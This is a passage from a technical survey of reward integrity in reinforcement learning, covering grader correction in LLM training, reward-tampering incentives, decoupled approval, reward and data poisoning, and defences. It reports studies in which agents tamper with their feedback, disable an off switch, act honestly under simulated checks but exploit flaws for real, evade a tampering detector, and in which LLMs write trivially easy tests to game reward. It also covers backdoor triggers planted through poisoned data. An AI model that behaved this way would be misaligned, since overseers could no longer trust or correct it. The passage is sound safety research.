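Many methods score a group of responses to the same prompt and define each response's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, and some also divide by the standard deviation. Suppose the old grader passes four of eight responses, one of them through a loophole. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the average is 0.5 and all four passes have an advantage of +0.5. Once the grader is fixed, only three pass and the average is 0.375. The loophole response now has an advantage of −0.375, so training makes it less likely instead of more likely. The advantages of the other seven responses change too, so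 the trainer has to recompute advantages for the whole group.

Some groups may no longer be available. DAPO, a common algorithm of this kind, discards groups in which every response has the same reward, because they give no signal. If the old grader passed all eight responses in a group and two had used the loophole, the corrected rewards would differ and so give a signal, but the trainer would already have discarded the group.

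In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly corrected a grader during training. Their system, LM2LM, trains a language model to propose better ways of training other language models. Testing a proposal properly can take 45 GPU-hours, and a run might need 25,600 tests, or more than a million GPU-hours. So a second language model, the grader, predicts how much each proposal would help, using a list of real experimental results in its prompt. The list starts with 100 results. At intervals, the researchers test some of the proposals the grader currently rates highest and add the outcomes to the list.

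These additions largely preserved the predictor's ability to rank proposals, which otherwise eventually fell below chance. Like the frozen reward models on Atari, the predictor without the additions was accurate at first but became unreliable as the policy moved towards proposals that it overrated.

LM2LM scores newly sampled proposals with the latest version of the predictor, so the experiment does not test what happens to old reward labels. However, LM2LM also adds its predictions to a pool of past results, which it uses to build prompts for later training. Unless it recalculates these predictions, an overestimate could remain in the pool after the predictor has improved, putting false information in the prompts rather than in the rewards.

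*Probe the Harness* (2026) trains language models on school mathematics problems with a delay between generating a batch and learning from it. In one test the delay is 32 updates, about a third of a 100-update run. This also comes close to the question, but the study varies the age of the samples, not the grader. If someone corrected the grader in such a system, the first batch with corrected scores would reach the trainer 32 updates later, unless the system rescored the batches already waiting.

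No published experiment seems to have corrected a grader partway through language-model training and compared recomputed rewards with uncorrected ones. The robot experiments suggest that uncorrected labels would do harm, but they don't show how much. A queue that uses each batch once would clear the old labels much sooner than a DQN buffer. Methods that compare responses within a group can omit the value network, which would leave no old value estimates to unlearn. The policy would still keep whatever it had learned from the loophole.

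## From 2019: whether learning from stored data changes the incentive to tamper with rewards

An agent, like its designers, may be able to change its reward function. If it did, relabelling would make the problem worse by recomputing every stored reward with the altered function. Leike and colleagues point out that a more accurate reward model would not help, because tampering bypasses or changes the model. Researchers have therefore asked which learning algorithms give an agent a reason to tamper, and whether algorithms that can learn from old data differ in this respect from those that can't.

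### A gridworld with an editable reward

Everitt and colleagues designed a small test case. An agent walks around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its reward is

R = w₁ × (diamonds in the goal area) + w₂ × (rocks in the goal area)

The weights w₁ and w₂ are each +1 or −1, and each has its own tile on the grid. Stepping on a tile flips the sign of its weight. The designers want diamonds, but they started the agent with the wrong weights, −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. A user stands on another tile, and visiting the user sets both weights to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks.

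Suppose the map holds one diamond and two rocks. With the initial weights, the agent can earn 2 per step by pushing in only the rocks. After visiting the user, it can earn 1 per step by pushing in only the diamond. It earns the most, 3 per step, by flipping the diamond weight and pushing in everything, so an optimal standard agent tampers with the weights. The intended reward for that outcome is 1 − 2 = −1.

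### Planning with the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues trace one remedy to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite their own code. In *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent predicts the states that each plan would lead to and scores all of them with the reward function it has now. At step k it maximises

Σ R(sₜ; wₖ) instead of Σ R(sₜ; wₜ)

where the sums run over future steps t, wₖ stands for the weights now, and wₜ for the weights at the time of the reward. Flipping the diamond weight no longer improves a plan, because the agent still scores a diamond at −1. (Modification-Considering Value Learning later used the idea to screen experience before training on it.)

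An agent of this kind can undo its own work. It might push rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then push the rocks out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues compare agents that take such reversals into account with agents that don't.

| Agent | Scores a plan with | Expects its later actions to follow | Best behaviour in the gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | The function in force at each step | The same function | Sets both weights to +1 and gathers everything |
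| Plans around changes | The current function | Whatever function is in force by then | Avoids the user and the weight tiles, and gathers rocks |
| Ignores changes | The current function | The current function | Passes the user and gathers diamonds |

The second agent avoids the user because, judged by its current function, gathering diamonds later would be a mistake. The third treats the user's tile like any other, so it is corrected only if the user is on its route. Everitt and colleagues do not think one design is always better. An agent that plans around changes would also protect a correct reward function from accidents.

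Both claims assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people could read it, the agent might change it to persuade them that it will cooperate. Both also assume that the reward depends only on the state of the world, not on which weights are in use at the time. The claim that the second agent would only want to preserve its reward function also assumes that changes to the function reveal nothing about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might provoke a change to learn from the user's reaction.

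Neither design stops an agent from giving misleading inputs to a reward function that it leaves intact. In another version of the gridworld, the agent can cover part of its camera's view with pictures of diamonds, and the current reward function would reward the pictures too. The analysis covers only agents that learn while they act. Everitt and colleagues expect many of the results to carry over in some form to agents that gather data and learn in separate phases, but they leave the details to later work.

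### What Q-learning ignores

Everitt and colleagues suggest that off-policy agents such as Q-learning may naturally ignore changes to the reward function, while some variants of SARSA may naturally plan around them. They do not prove this, and they base it on two papers about a different kind of intervention, in which somebody changes the agent's actions.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied an agent whose supervisor sometimes takes control of it. They wanted the agent to keep learning the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. One of their examples has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action a earns a reward of 1 and leads to the second state, while action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there. In the second state, a earns 1 and b earns 0. The supervisor interrupts only in the second state, by forcing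 the agent to take b.

Without interruptions, always choosing a is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and staying in the first state is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If the supervisor interrupts at least half the time, choosing a earns 1 immediately, at most 0.25 from the next step after discounting, and at most 0.5 from all later steps. The total is at most 1.75, which is less than the 1.8 from staying.

SARSA's targets follow the actions the agent actually took, including forced ones, so it learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning's targets do not, so it still learns a value of 2 and keeps choosing *a*.

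Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary SARSA does not. SARSA gains the property if its update target is changed slightly to use an action sampled from the agent's own policy instead of the one the supervisor forced. The proofs assume a table of values, a finite environment in which every state is reachable from every other, and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. The supervisor therefore cannot interrupt every time, although the probability of an interruption may slowly approach 1. The paper leaves open whether policy-search methods such as REINFORCE can be given the same property.

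Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended the analysis to any rule that replaces the agent's chosen action, even one that first inspects the whole policy. The difference between Q-learning and SARSA comes from whether the target uses the action that the policy would choose or the action that someone else imposed. Earlier experimenters had attributed it to learning off-policy or on-policy, but Langlois and Everitt showed that the modified SARSA, which is on-policy, converges to the same values as Q-learning.

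In one test gridworld, a supervisor could use an off switch to stop the agent unless the agent disabled it first. Q-learning and the modified SARSA left the switch alone. Ordinary SARSA disabled it, and so did an evolution strategy, which tries many policies and favours those with the highest total reward. In a second gridworld, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and the modified SARSA drank it, while ordinary SARSA and the evolution strategy avoided it. An agent that ignores changes to its own actions is easier to stop, but it also does less to avoid damaging itself.

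In a third test, the agent could do a task either in a simulation or for real, and the task had a flaw it could exploit. Doing the task without exploiting the flaw earned a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 for real, and exploiting it earned 1 more in either case. If the agent chose the real task, the supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor ended the real task with a reward of −3.

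Q-learning tried to exploit the flaw both in the simulation and for real, and the supervisor kept catching it. The evolution strategy learned to work honestly in the simulation and exploit the flaw for real. Each algorithm reached the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning arguably preferable here, despite its low reward, because its behaviour makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

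### From changed actions to changed rewards

These results depend on which action the agent records. Q-learning ignores the supervisor's intervention if each stored transition contains the action that the supervisor imposed. If it contains the action that the policy proposed, Q-learning treats the intervention as part of the environment and learns to plan around it. Langlois and Everitt point out that recording the proposed actions would teach Q-learning to avoid the whisky. By the same logic, Q-learning would also learn to disable the off switch. The format of a replay buffer could therefore determine whether an agent learns to resist its supervisor.

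Extending the argument from actions to rewards is harder to justify. Q-learning's maximum removes a forced action from the target, but the target still contains the reward the agent received. Suppose a Q-learning agent in the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld can see the two weights. Its records from after a flip contain a reward of 3 per step, and bootstrapping carries that value back to the move that flipped the weight. Ordinary Q-learning therefore learns to tamper, like the standard agent in the table.

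To ignore reward changes, a Q-learning agent would have to compute every reward in its targets with its current reward function. Relabelling does this, but it protects the agent only until that function changes. If the agent accidentally flipped a weight while exploring, relabelling would then use the altered function. The theorems about interrupted agents do not cover any of this.

### Asking about one action while taking another

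Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tried to break the connection between an act of tampering and the feedback on that act. Their agent learns from *approval*, a supervisor's score for how good an action is. The score already accounts for the action's long-term effects, so the agent maximises only the immediate score (γ = 0). This removes its incentive to set up later opportunities to tamper, but not its incentive to tamper when that would raise the immediate score.

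*Decoupled approval* addresses this second problem. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It takes one and asks the supervisor about the other, which Uesato and colleagues call the *query*.

An example in the paper's appendix has a good action with a true approval of 1 and a tampering action with a true approval of 0. Tampering adds 10 to the score returned at that step. An agent that asks about the action it takes receives 1 for the good action and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If the agent instead chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, and tampers half the time, the corruption adds an average of 5 to either query. The scores then average 6 for the good action and 5 for tampering, which preserves the true difference of 1.

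The same reasoning works for any policy. Let δ(s, k) be the true approval of query k in state s, and let c be the amount that the agent's action adds to the score. The average policy-gradient update is

E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]

The last term splits into a product because c depends on the action taken, and the agent drew the query independently of that action. The second factor in the product is zero, because the probabilities of all queries add up to 1:

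E[∇ log π(k | s)] = Σₖ π(k | s) ∇ log π(k | s) = Σₖ ∇π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0

The corruption still makes individual updates noisier, but their average is the same as it would have been without tampering. The derivation requires the corruption to be additive and the same size for every query.

The cancellation also requires the queries to come from the current policy. If an older policy chose them, the average of ∇ log π(k | s) is generally not zero, so the corruption no longer cancels. Weighting each query by its full importance ratio would restore the cancellation, but many methods for old data truncate these ratios, which could leave some of the corruption in place.

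### How a changing policy brings the problem back

The Q-learning version of decoupled approval moves its estimate for a query towards the score it observes:

Q(s, k) ← Q(s, k) + α [observed score − Q(s, k)]

Uesato and colleagues found that this simple version can learn to tamper, even in the two-action example. To see why with a simplified calculation, suppose that α = 0.1 and that, both when acting and when asking, the agent chooses the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time.

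While the agent favours tampering, the corruption averages 9. Queries about tampering return 9 on average, and queries about the good action return 10. The estimate for tampering settles near 9, while the estimate for the good action rises towards 10. It rises slowly because the agent queries the good action in only a tenth of its steps.

Once the good action's estimate passes 9, the agent switches to it. The corruption now averages only 1, so the average scores drop to 2 for the good action and 1 for tampering. Both estimates are far too high, but the agent now asks about the good action nine times as often. The average changes in the next step are

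good action: 0.9 × 0.1 × (2 − 9) = −0.63

tampering: 0.1 × 0.1 × (1 − 9) = −0.08

The good action immediately falls behind again and takes about 50 steps to catch up. The agent therefore favours tampering almost all the time, even though the good action has the higher expected score at every step.

Uesato and colleagues call this *confounding*. The query and the action are independent under any one policy, but the policy affects both, and it changes during training. The agent asks about tampering most often in the periods when it tampers most, so high scores become associated with those queries.

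Their correction divides the learning rate by the probability of the query, so rare queries move the estimates further. The changes after the switch become

good action: 0.9 × (0.1/0.9) × (2 − 9) = −0.7

tampering: 0.1 × (0.1/0.1) × (1 − 9) = −0.8

Now the good action's estimate stays higher. Uesato and colleagues proved that, with a lookup table, the gap between the two estimates converges to the true difference in approval, which is 1 here.

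They also ran each method 100 times from random starting values. The estimates favoured the good action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs with the correction and in 15 runs without it. An agent that made queries about its own actions had no such runs. The policy-gradient version succeeded in 95 runs.

The same confounding could arise in a replay buffer, which mixes data from many policies. Suppose a buffer holds 100 queries from an old policy that tampered 90% of the time and 100 from a new policy that tampers 10% of the time, with queries about each action in the same proportions. Then 90 of the 100 queries about tampering come from the old policy, where the corruption averaged 9, so the average score for tampering is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2. Only 10 of the 100 queries about the good action come from the old policy, so the average score for that action is 1 + 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.8.

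The good action scores 1 higher than tampering within each policy's data, but tampering looks much better when the data are combined. Weighting each query by the inverse of its original probability gives averages of 6 for the good action and 5 for tampering, so the good action correctly ranks higher. A learner can do this only if the buffer stores those probabilities.

### Tampering in a 3D world

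Uesato and colleagues then tested neural networks in a simulated 3D world. In the task *Unlock Door*, small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. The agent receives its feedback through pairs of blocks in the same world. The distance between the two blocks in a pair encodes the score, so the agent can change the score by pushing or throwing a block.

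The approval scores came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards and did not penalise tampering. The experimenters counted an episode as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Q-learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
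| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline trained on true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent was a version of R2D2, which learns off-policy from replayed data, yet it tampered in most episodes. This is the clearest evidence that a Q-learning agent can learn to tamper with its reward even though Q-learning ignores forced actions.

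The baseline had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% probably reflects accidental collisions. Decoupled policy gradients tampered no more often than the baseline. Decoupled Q-learning tampered about twice as often, perhaps because the correction works less well with a neural network than with a table.

Most of the improvement in Q-learning came when approval replaced reward, before decoupling was added, and tampering fell from 78% to 26%. That switch changed both the feedback and the planning horizon, and the approval network already encoded which actions led to apples. The approval agents still tampered when they came across a block on their way to the apples. One agent threw the block to get a high score, then continued the task.

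The experimenters trained most agents twice, with different random seeds, and evaluated each over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates varied by less than 3% between seeds, except for the standard agent, whose rate varied by 20% across three seeds. Decoupling changed the rates by more than this, though two seeds are a small sample. Returns varied by less than 1, so the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 means little.

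Penalising tampering directly worked badly. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering, and it caught nearly all the tampering by a standard agent that it had not seen before. But an agent trained with the detector as a penalty learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without triggering the detector.

Decoupling made no clear difference in a second task, *Seek-Avoid*, where the approval network had learned to avoid tampering. The approval agents tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes with or without decoupling, while the standard agent tampered in 68%. Decoupling may therefore matter most when the supervisor cannot recognise tampering. In experiments without neural networks, decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80% of the approver's return in all 1,000 small, randomly generated environments, while the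 coupled version did so in 35% of them.

### When the corruption depends on the query

Uesato and colleagues think their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. An action might raise the score only for queries about itself, for example by persuading the supervisor that this action is excellent. Suppose the tampering action in the earlier example adds 10 only to the scores for queries about tampering, and the agent tampers with probability p. Those queries then return 10p on average, while queries about the good action return 1.

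When p is above 0.1, tampering looks better than the good action and learning makes it more common, while below 0.1 learning makes it rarer. Uesato and colleagues similarly suspect that decoupling could remain safe if tampering is rare enough at every step, but they did not prove it. If a corruption always replaced the score with the same number, the agent would have nothing to learn from.

Approval is also hard to supply because the supervisor has to judge actions that the agent did not take, including their long-term effects. In *Unlock Door*, a network with access to the true rewards supplied the approval over roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could score.

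Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, kept the approval and the one-step optimisation but not the independent queries, and tested the method on language models. In one task, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. The model's measured reward rose while its score on better, hidden tests stayed low. The new method trained each step only on its own reward and approval, so writing easy tests could not earn credit from the later coding step. The model's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on the hidden tests. The researchers ran each method with ten random seeds.

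The approval in this method must come from a prediction of how useful a step will be, not from what happened afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues found that hacks spread over several steps can return when approval depends on outcomes. Basing approval scores on the outcomes of stored rollouts could therefore restore the incentive that the method removes. The method does not prevent single-step hacks, such as telling users what they want to hear.

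## From 2020: falsified records and what defends against them

An outsider can also corrupt an agent's feedback, and may alter the observations or actions in its records. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that many systems take their rewards from users, for example from clicks on a recommendation or the tone of a reply to a chatbot. Any user of such a system can feed it false rewards.

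Some attackers alter the data while the agent collects it. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) notes that a change at one step then affects the rest of the trajectory. Others edit the records after storage. These edits don't change the agent's past behaviour, but the attacker can see the whole dataset before deciding what to change. Zhang, Ma and colleagues consider this the easier problem for an attacker. A buffer also prolongs the effect of a single intrusion. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) makes this point about a classifier of network traffic, which trains on its stored examples again in every later round.

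### What small changes can do

An attacker may want the agent to perform badly, to follow a policy the attacker has chosen, or to behave normally until it observes a particular signal, called a *trigger*.

Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much false rewards can lower performance. They trained two variants of DQN on four simple control tasks, and four other algorithms, including PPO and soft actor-critic, on four simulated robots. The attacker knew neither the algorithm nor how the environment worked, and could alter the reward in 0.5% to 20% of training steps.

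Altering rewards at random steps usually made little difference. If every episode has the same length, such changes lower the expected return of every policy equally, so their ranking stays the same. Changes that depended on the agent's action usually led to much worse policies, with exceptions such as one DQN variant on the moon-landing task. Xu and colleagues scored each run by the best policy it reached, so the final policies may have been even worse. They also allowed fairly large changes to single rewards, and a check for unusual values might have caught some of them.

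Earlier methods for planting backdoor triggers relied on rewards far outside the normal range, which a simple check detects. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, showed that altering stored actions can succeed even when every reward stays within its normal range, so checking reward ranges is not enough.

They trained PPO agents on seven tasks, including Atari games, simplified driving and defending a computer network, and altered between 0.1% and 10% of the steps. In five tasks, the agents took the attacker's chosen action every time the trigger appeared. In the other two, they took it 93% and 62% of the time, while earlier methods stayed below 6% when limited to normal rewards. The agents performed almost as well as usual without the trigger, so ordinary testing would probably not have revealed the problem.

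### When false rewards can force a policy

For Q-learning with a lookup table, Zhang, Ma and colleagues worked out how large the changes to individual rewards have to be. If no change exceeds Δ, the Q-values can be wrong in the long run by at most Δ/(1 − γ), the same total that a constant error of Δ in every stored reward label would produce. To reverse the ranking of two actions, an attacker has to raise one value and lower the other, so a gap of more than 2Δ/(1 − γ) is safe. The agent therefore still learns the correct policy if

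Δ < ½ (1 − γ) × (smallest gap between the best and second-best action in any state)

In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, the smallest gap between action values is in cell 2, where going down is worth 0.9 and going up 0.73. Changes of less than about 0.009 to each reward cannot alter the final policy. An attacker who wants the agent to go up in every cell is certain to fail with changes below 0.04, and can succeed with changes above 0.77. The theorems do not establish whether changes between those sizes can succeed. Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that good and bad actions differ widely in value, which makes poisoning harder.

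Their thresholds limit how much a reward changes but don't keep the changed reward within a fixed range. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, asked what happens if every reward, true or falsified, must lie between 0 and 1. They gave an example with two states and two-step episodes, in which the agent can stay or switch states at each step.

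| State | True reward for staying | True reward for switching |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 1 |
| Second | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the agent always to stay, and may alter only the rewards for switching. An agent that starts in the first state and stays twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it instead switches and then stays, it earns the altered reward for switching plus 0.6. The attacker cannot push the altered reward below 0, so switching first earns at least 0.6 and the agent will prefer it. Without this lower limit, any altered reward below −0.1 would force the agent to stay.

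Rangi and colleagues proved that when rewards are unbounded, an attacker can force any policy on any efficient learner by altering rewards alone. The total alteration needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, so a hundred times as many episodes require only about ten times as much. When rewards are bounded, an attacker is sure to succeed only by both altering rewards and interfering with actions.

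The impossibility result depends on the attacker not changing the rewards for the desired actions. Rangi and colleagues assume this because a successful attacker would otherwise have to keep falsifying rewards for as long as the agent trained. Somebody who edits a finished dataset only has to falsify the rewards once. If the attacker in the example could also raise the first state's reward for staying from 0.25 to 0.35, well within the limits, staying twice would be worth 0.7 and the attack could succeed. Bounded rewards therefore protect a learner that is still collecting data better than they protect a stored dataset. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) extends this work to environments whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, and finds that some are intrinsically robust.

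### Working backwards from the poisoned rewards

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, designed a defence for an agent that sees only the poisoned reward function. They assumed that the attacker makes the smallest overall change (measured by the sum of squares) that puts its chosen policy ahead of all others by a certain margin, but they set no limit on the size of that change.

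A case with one state and two actions shows why this helps. Suppose the good action has a true reward of 1 and the bad action 0, and the attacker wants the bad action to appear better by 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this sets the good action's reward to 0.45 and the bad action's to 0.55. An undefended agent then takes the bad action and receives its true reward of 0.

A defended agent detects that the bad action leads by exactly 0.1, the gap that an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible would leave. The true rewards could then be 0.45 + α for the good action and 0.55 − α for the bad one, where α is zero or any positive number. If the agent takes the bad action more often than the good one, a large α makes its true return very low. If it takes each action half the time, α cancels out and it earns 0.5. Favouring the good action would guarantee slightly less, because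 α might be zero, so an even split gives the highest guaranteed return.

The full method solves the same problem for all states at once. It guarantees that the policy's true return is at least as high as its return under the poisoned rewards. The agent can calculate this second return. In a simulated chain of four states, the attacker's policy had a true score of −0.42, the defended policy 0.03 and the best possible policy 0.34.

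An agent that does not know the attacker's margin needs an upper limit on it. The guarantee no longer holds if the attacker changes the rewards more than necessary, and in some environments the defended policy can do worse than the attacker's own policy. Banihashem and colleagues also assume that the agent knows how the environment works and that only the rewards are false.

### Learning when some of the records are false

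In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset and collects nothing new. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let an attacker inspect such a dataset and replace any fraction ε of its transitions with anything at all. They proved that some loss is then unavoidable. In the worst case it is proportional to

d × H × ε

where H is the length of an episode and d is the number of features that describe states and actions. With a lookup table, d is the number of state-action pairs.

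The number of pairs matters because the attacker can concentrate on one of them. If a dataset covers 100 pairs equally, an attacker who falsifies 1% of it can falsify every record of one pair. More data does not help, because the number of records the attacker can falsify grows in proportion.

Their own algorithm replaces ordinary regression with a version that resists outliers. If the data cover every relevant direction of the feature space well, the algorithm comes close to the unavoidable loss without being given ε. Otherwise, it must also be pessimistic, lowering its estimates where the data are thin, and it needs ε or an upper bound on ε to set the size of the reduction.

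Every algorithm needs to know what fraction of the records might be false. Suppose there are two actions and no further states. A tenth of the records are of the first action, with an average reward of 1, and the rest are of the second, with an average of 0.5. If the data are clean, the first action is better. But the dataset would look the same if the first action always gave a reward of 0 and an attacker had falsified exactly that tenth of the records. A learner that does well on clean data has to choose the first action, and it loses 0.5 per choice if those records are false. If it knew that up to a tenth of the records might be false, it could choose the second action to be safe. An agent that can still act could test the first action by trying it many times.

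*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2024) extended such guarantees to data in which people compare behaviours instead of giving numerical rewards. Its method learns a range of plausible reward models, then a policy that is pessimistic across that range.

These proofs mostly concern linear models. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) tested neural networks on three simulated robots, using data that a soft actor-critic agent had produced during its training. In separate tests, they corrupted the states, actions, rewards or next states in 30% of the transitions. Some changes were random and others adversarial. On the scale below, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, and each percentage is the drop in score compared with clean data.

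| Learner | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 23.7 (−0.4%) | 20.5 (−13%) |
| EDAC | 23.5 (−69%) | 21.7 (−71%) |
| MSG | 17.0 (−62%) | 13.7 (−70%) |
| Conservative Q-learning | 35.5 (−42%) | 26.6 (−67%) |
| Implicit Q-learning | 43.6 (−31%) | 33.1 (−46%) |
| Robust implicit Q-learning | 60.0 (−17%) | 56.2 (−22%) |

EDAC and MSG, pessimistic methods that use many value networks, lost the most performance. Plain imitation lost the least under either kind of corruption, but its performance was already low without corruption. Implicit Q-learning lies in between, because it imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high estimated advantages.

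Falsified next states did the most damage to implicit Q-learning. They produced occasional extreme targets, which dominate training when the loss squares every error. The robust version therefore uses the Huber loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. It also puts all state measurements on a common scale. Finally, it takes a low value from the estimates of several networks, which penalises records on which the networks disagree. Removing the Huber loss reduced performance more than removing either of the other two changes.

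Yang, Zhong and colleagues also proved that the harm to implicit Q-learning approaches zero as the dataset grows, but only if the total corruption grows more slowly than the dataset. The 30% corruption in their experiments does not meet this condition, so the evidence for robustness at that level comes from the experiments, which used four runs per setting. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) reports that offline learners tend to tolerate small random errors in rewards but fail when the errors are large.

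*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead guarantees a minimum expected return for a trained policy, provided the attacker altered no more than a stated number of transitions or whole episodes. The method adds noise during training and then calculates this minimum. The noise reduced performance on a simulated running robot, where the average return fell from 96.5 with normal training to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 with increasing amounts of noise.

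### Detecting changes to stored data

A system can also check whether anybody has changed its records since it stored them. *dataRLsec* (2026) does this for a small, trusted reference dataset. Before training, it computes a *hash* of the file, a short fingerprint that almost certainly changes if any part of the file does, and compares it with a saved one. It then trains a network to distinguish the reference data from the larger, possibly contaminated dataset, and uses this network to weight the records in imitation learning.

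The hash check works regardless of how much data an attacker alters, since it detects one changed record as reliably as a million. But it works only if the file was clean when the system computed the first fingerprint. It would miss a false reward from a malicious user, because the reward was false before it was stored. If the saved fingerprint is missing, dataRLsec computes a new one from the current file, so designers should keep the original where an intruder cannot delete it.

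Replay buffers are harder to check because they change constantly. A system could fingerprint each transition when it enters the buffer, but relabelling would then look like tampering. The system could instead fingerprint the state, action and next state separately from the reward. Relabelling would overwrite any false reward labels with fresh ones, provided that the reward model had not learned from false data, and the fingerprints would reveal tampering with the other fields. None of the studies described here tests this combination.

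### When wrong rewards do no harm

Offline learners sometimes do well with rewards that are completely wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 agents on standard datasets of simulated robots. They replaced every reward label with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. On several datasets of a hopping robot, agents trained on wrong labels clearly outperformed the policy that had collected the data, and some outperformed agents trained on the correct labels.

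Li and colleagues attribute this to a combination of pessimism and limited data. A pessimistic learner gives low values to actions that may lead to states outside its dataset, so it favors actions that keep it among recorded states for as long as possible, a tendency they call a *survival instinct*. The hopping robot's episodes end when it falls, and for the tests with wrong labels the researchers removed the final transition of each fall. Falling therefore takes the robot outside the data, and it has to keep hopping to stay within the data.

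They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic learner finds a nearly optimal policy if either the rewards are correct or the data have a *positive bias*. Data have this bias if every policy that stays within them and does well on the wrong rewards also does well at the real task. Data from an expert have it, since a learner can stay within them only by acting like the expert. Data from much worse policies can have it too, if bad episodes end early.

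The effect weakened on datasets that contained many different kinds of behaviour, because only the reward distinguished good ways of staying within the data from bad ones. It also failed on most datasets of a running robot whose episodes all lasted 1,000 steps, where agents trained with wrong labels usually did no better than imitation. Results also depended on the learning algorithm. Conservative Q-learning failed almost completely with wrong labels on a walking robot, while two methods with stronger theoretical guarantees of pessimism did well on some of the same data.

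The two sets of experiments conflict less than they first appear to. Yang, Zhong and colleagues took all their data from an agent's training history, which mixes the behaviour of many policies. Li and colleagues found that wrong labels in this kind of data generally hurt the performance of the hopping and walking robots. A replay buffer is also a training history, so the survival instinct can't be relied on to protect an agent that learns from one. An agent that keeps exploring has even less protection, because it does not stay within its data.

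The finding is also weak evidence about falsified states and actions, because Li and colleagues changed only the rewards. The records still showed correctly what the robot had done and what had happened next. If an attacker alters those fields, pessimism, which keeps the agent within the data, could lead it to follow the false records.

Designers can use the survival instinct by choosing what goes into the dataset. Li and colleagues removed all transitions marked as unsafe from a set of safety benchmarks and trained two ordinary pessimistic learners on the rest. These learners performed about as well as the best specialised methods, although they remained unsafe on some tasks, in which the robot had to move in circles. Li and colleagues also recommend training every offline method with wrong rewards as a control. Without that control, a defence against poisoned rewards may appear to work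 when the agent would have done just as well with no reward information.

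## From 2024: language models trained on samples from their own earlier versions

In reinforcement learning, language models mostly learn from responses they wrote minutes or hours earlier, and rarely from a buffer of a million transitions. Even these recent responses can come from a policy noticeably different from the current one, and the learning signal can then be wrong even though nobody has falsified anything.

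A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0 for a wrong one.

### GRPO: PPO without a value network

Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in 2024, in their work on the mathematics model DeepSeekMath. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G responses and a grader scores them. The advantage of response i is

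Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If three of eight responses are correct, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.29, and each wrong one −0.77. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, whether or not it helped. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RLAX*, which describes Apple's training system, give the full objective as

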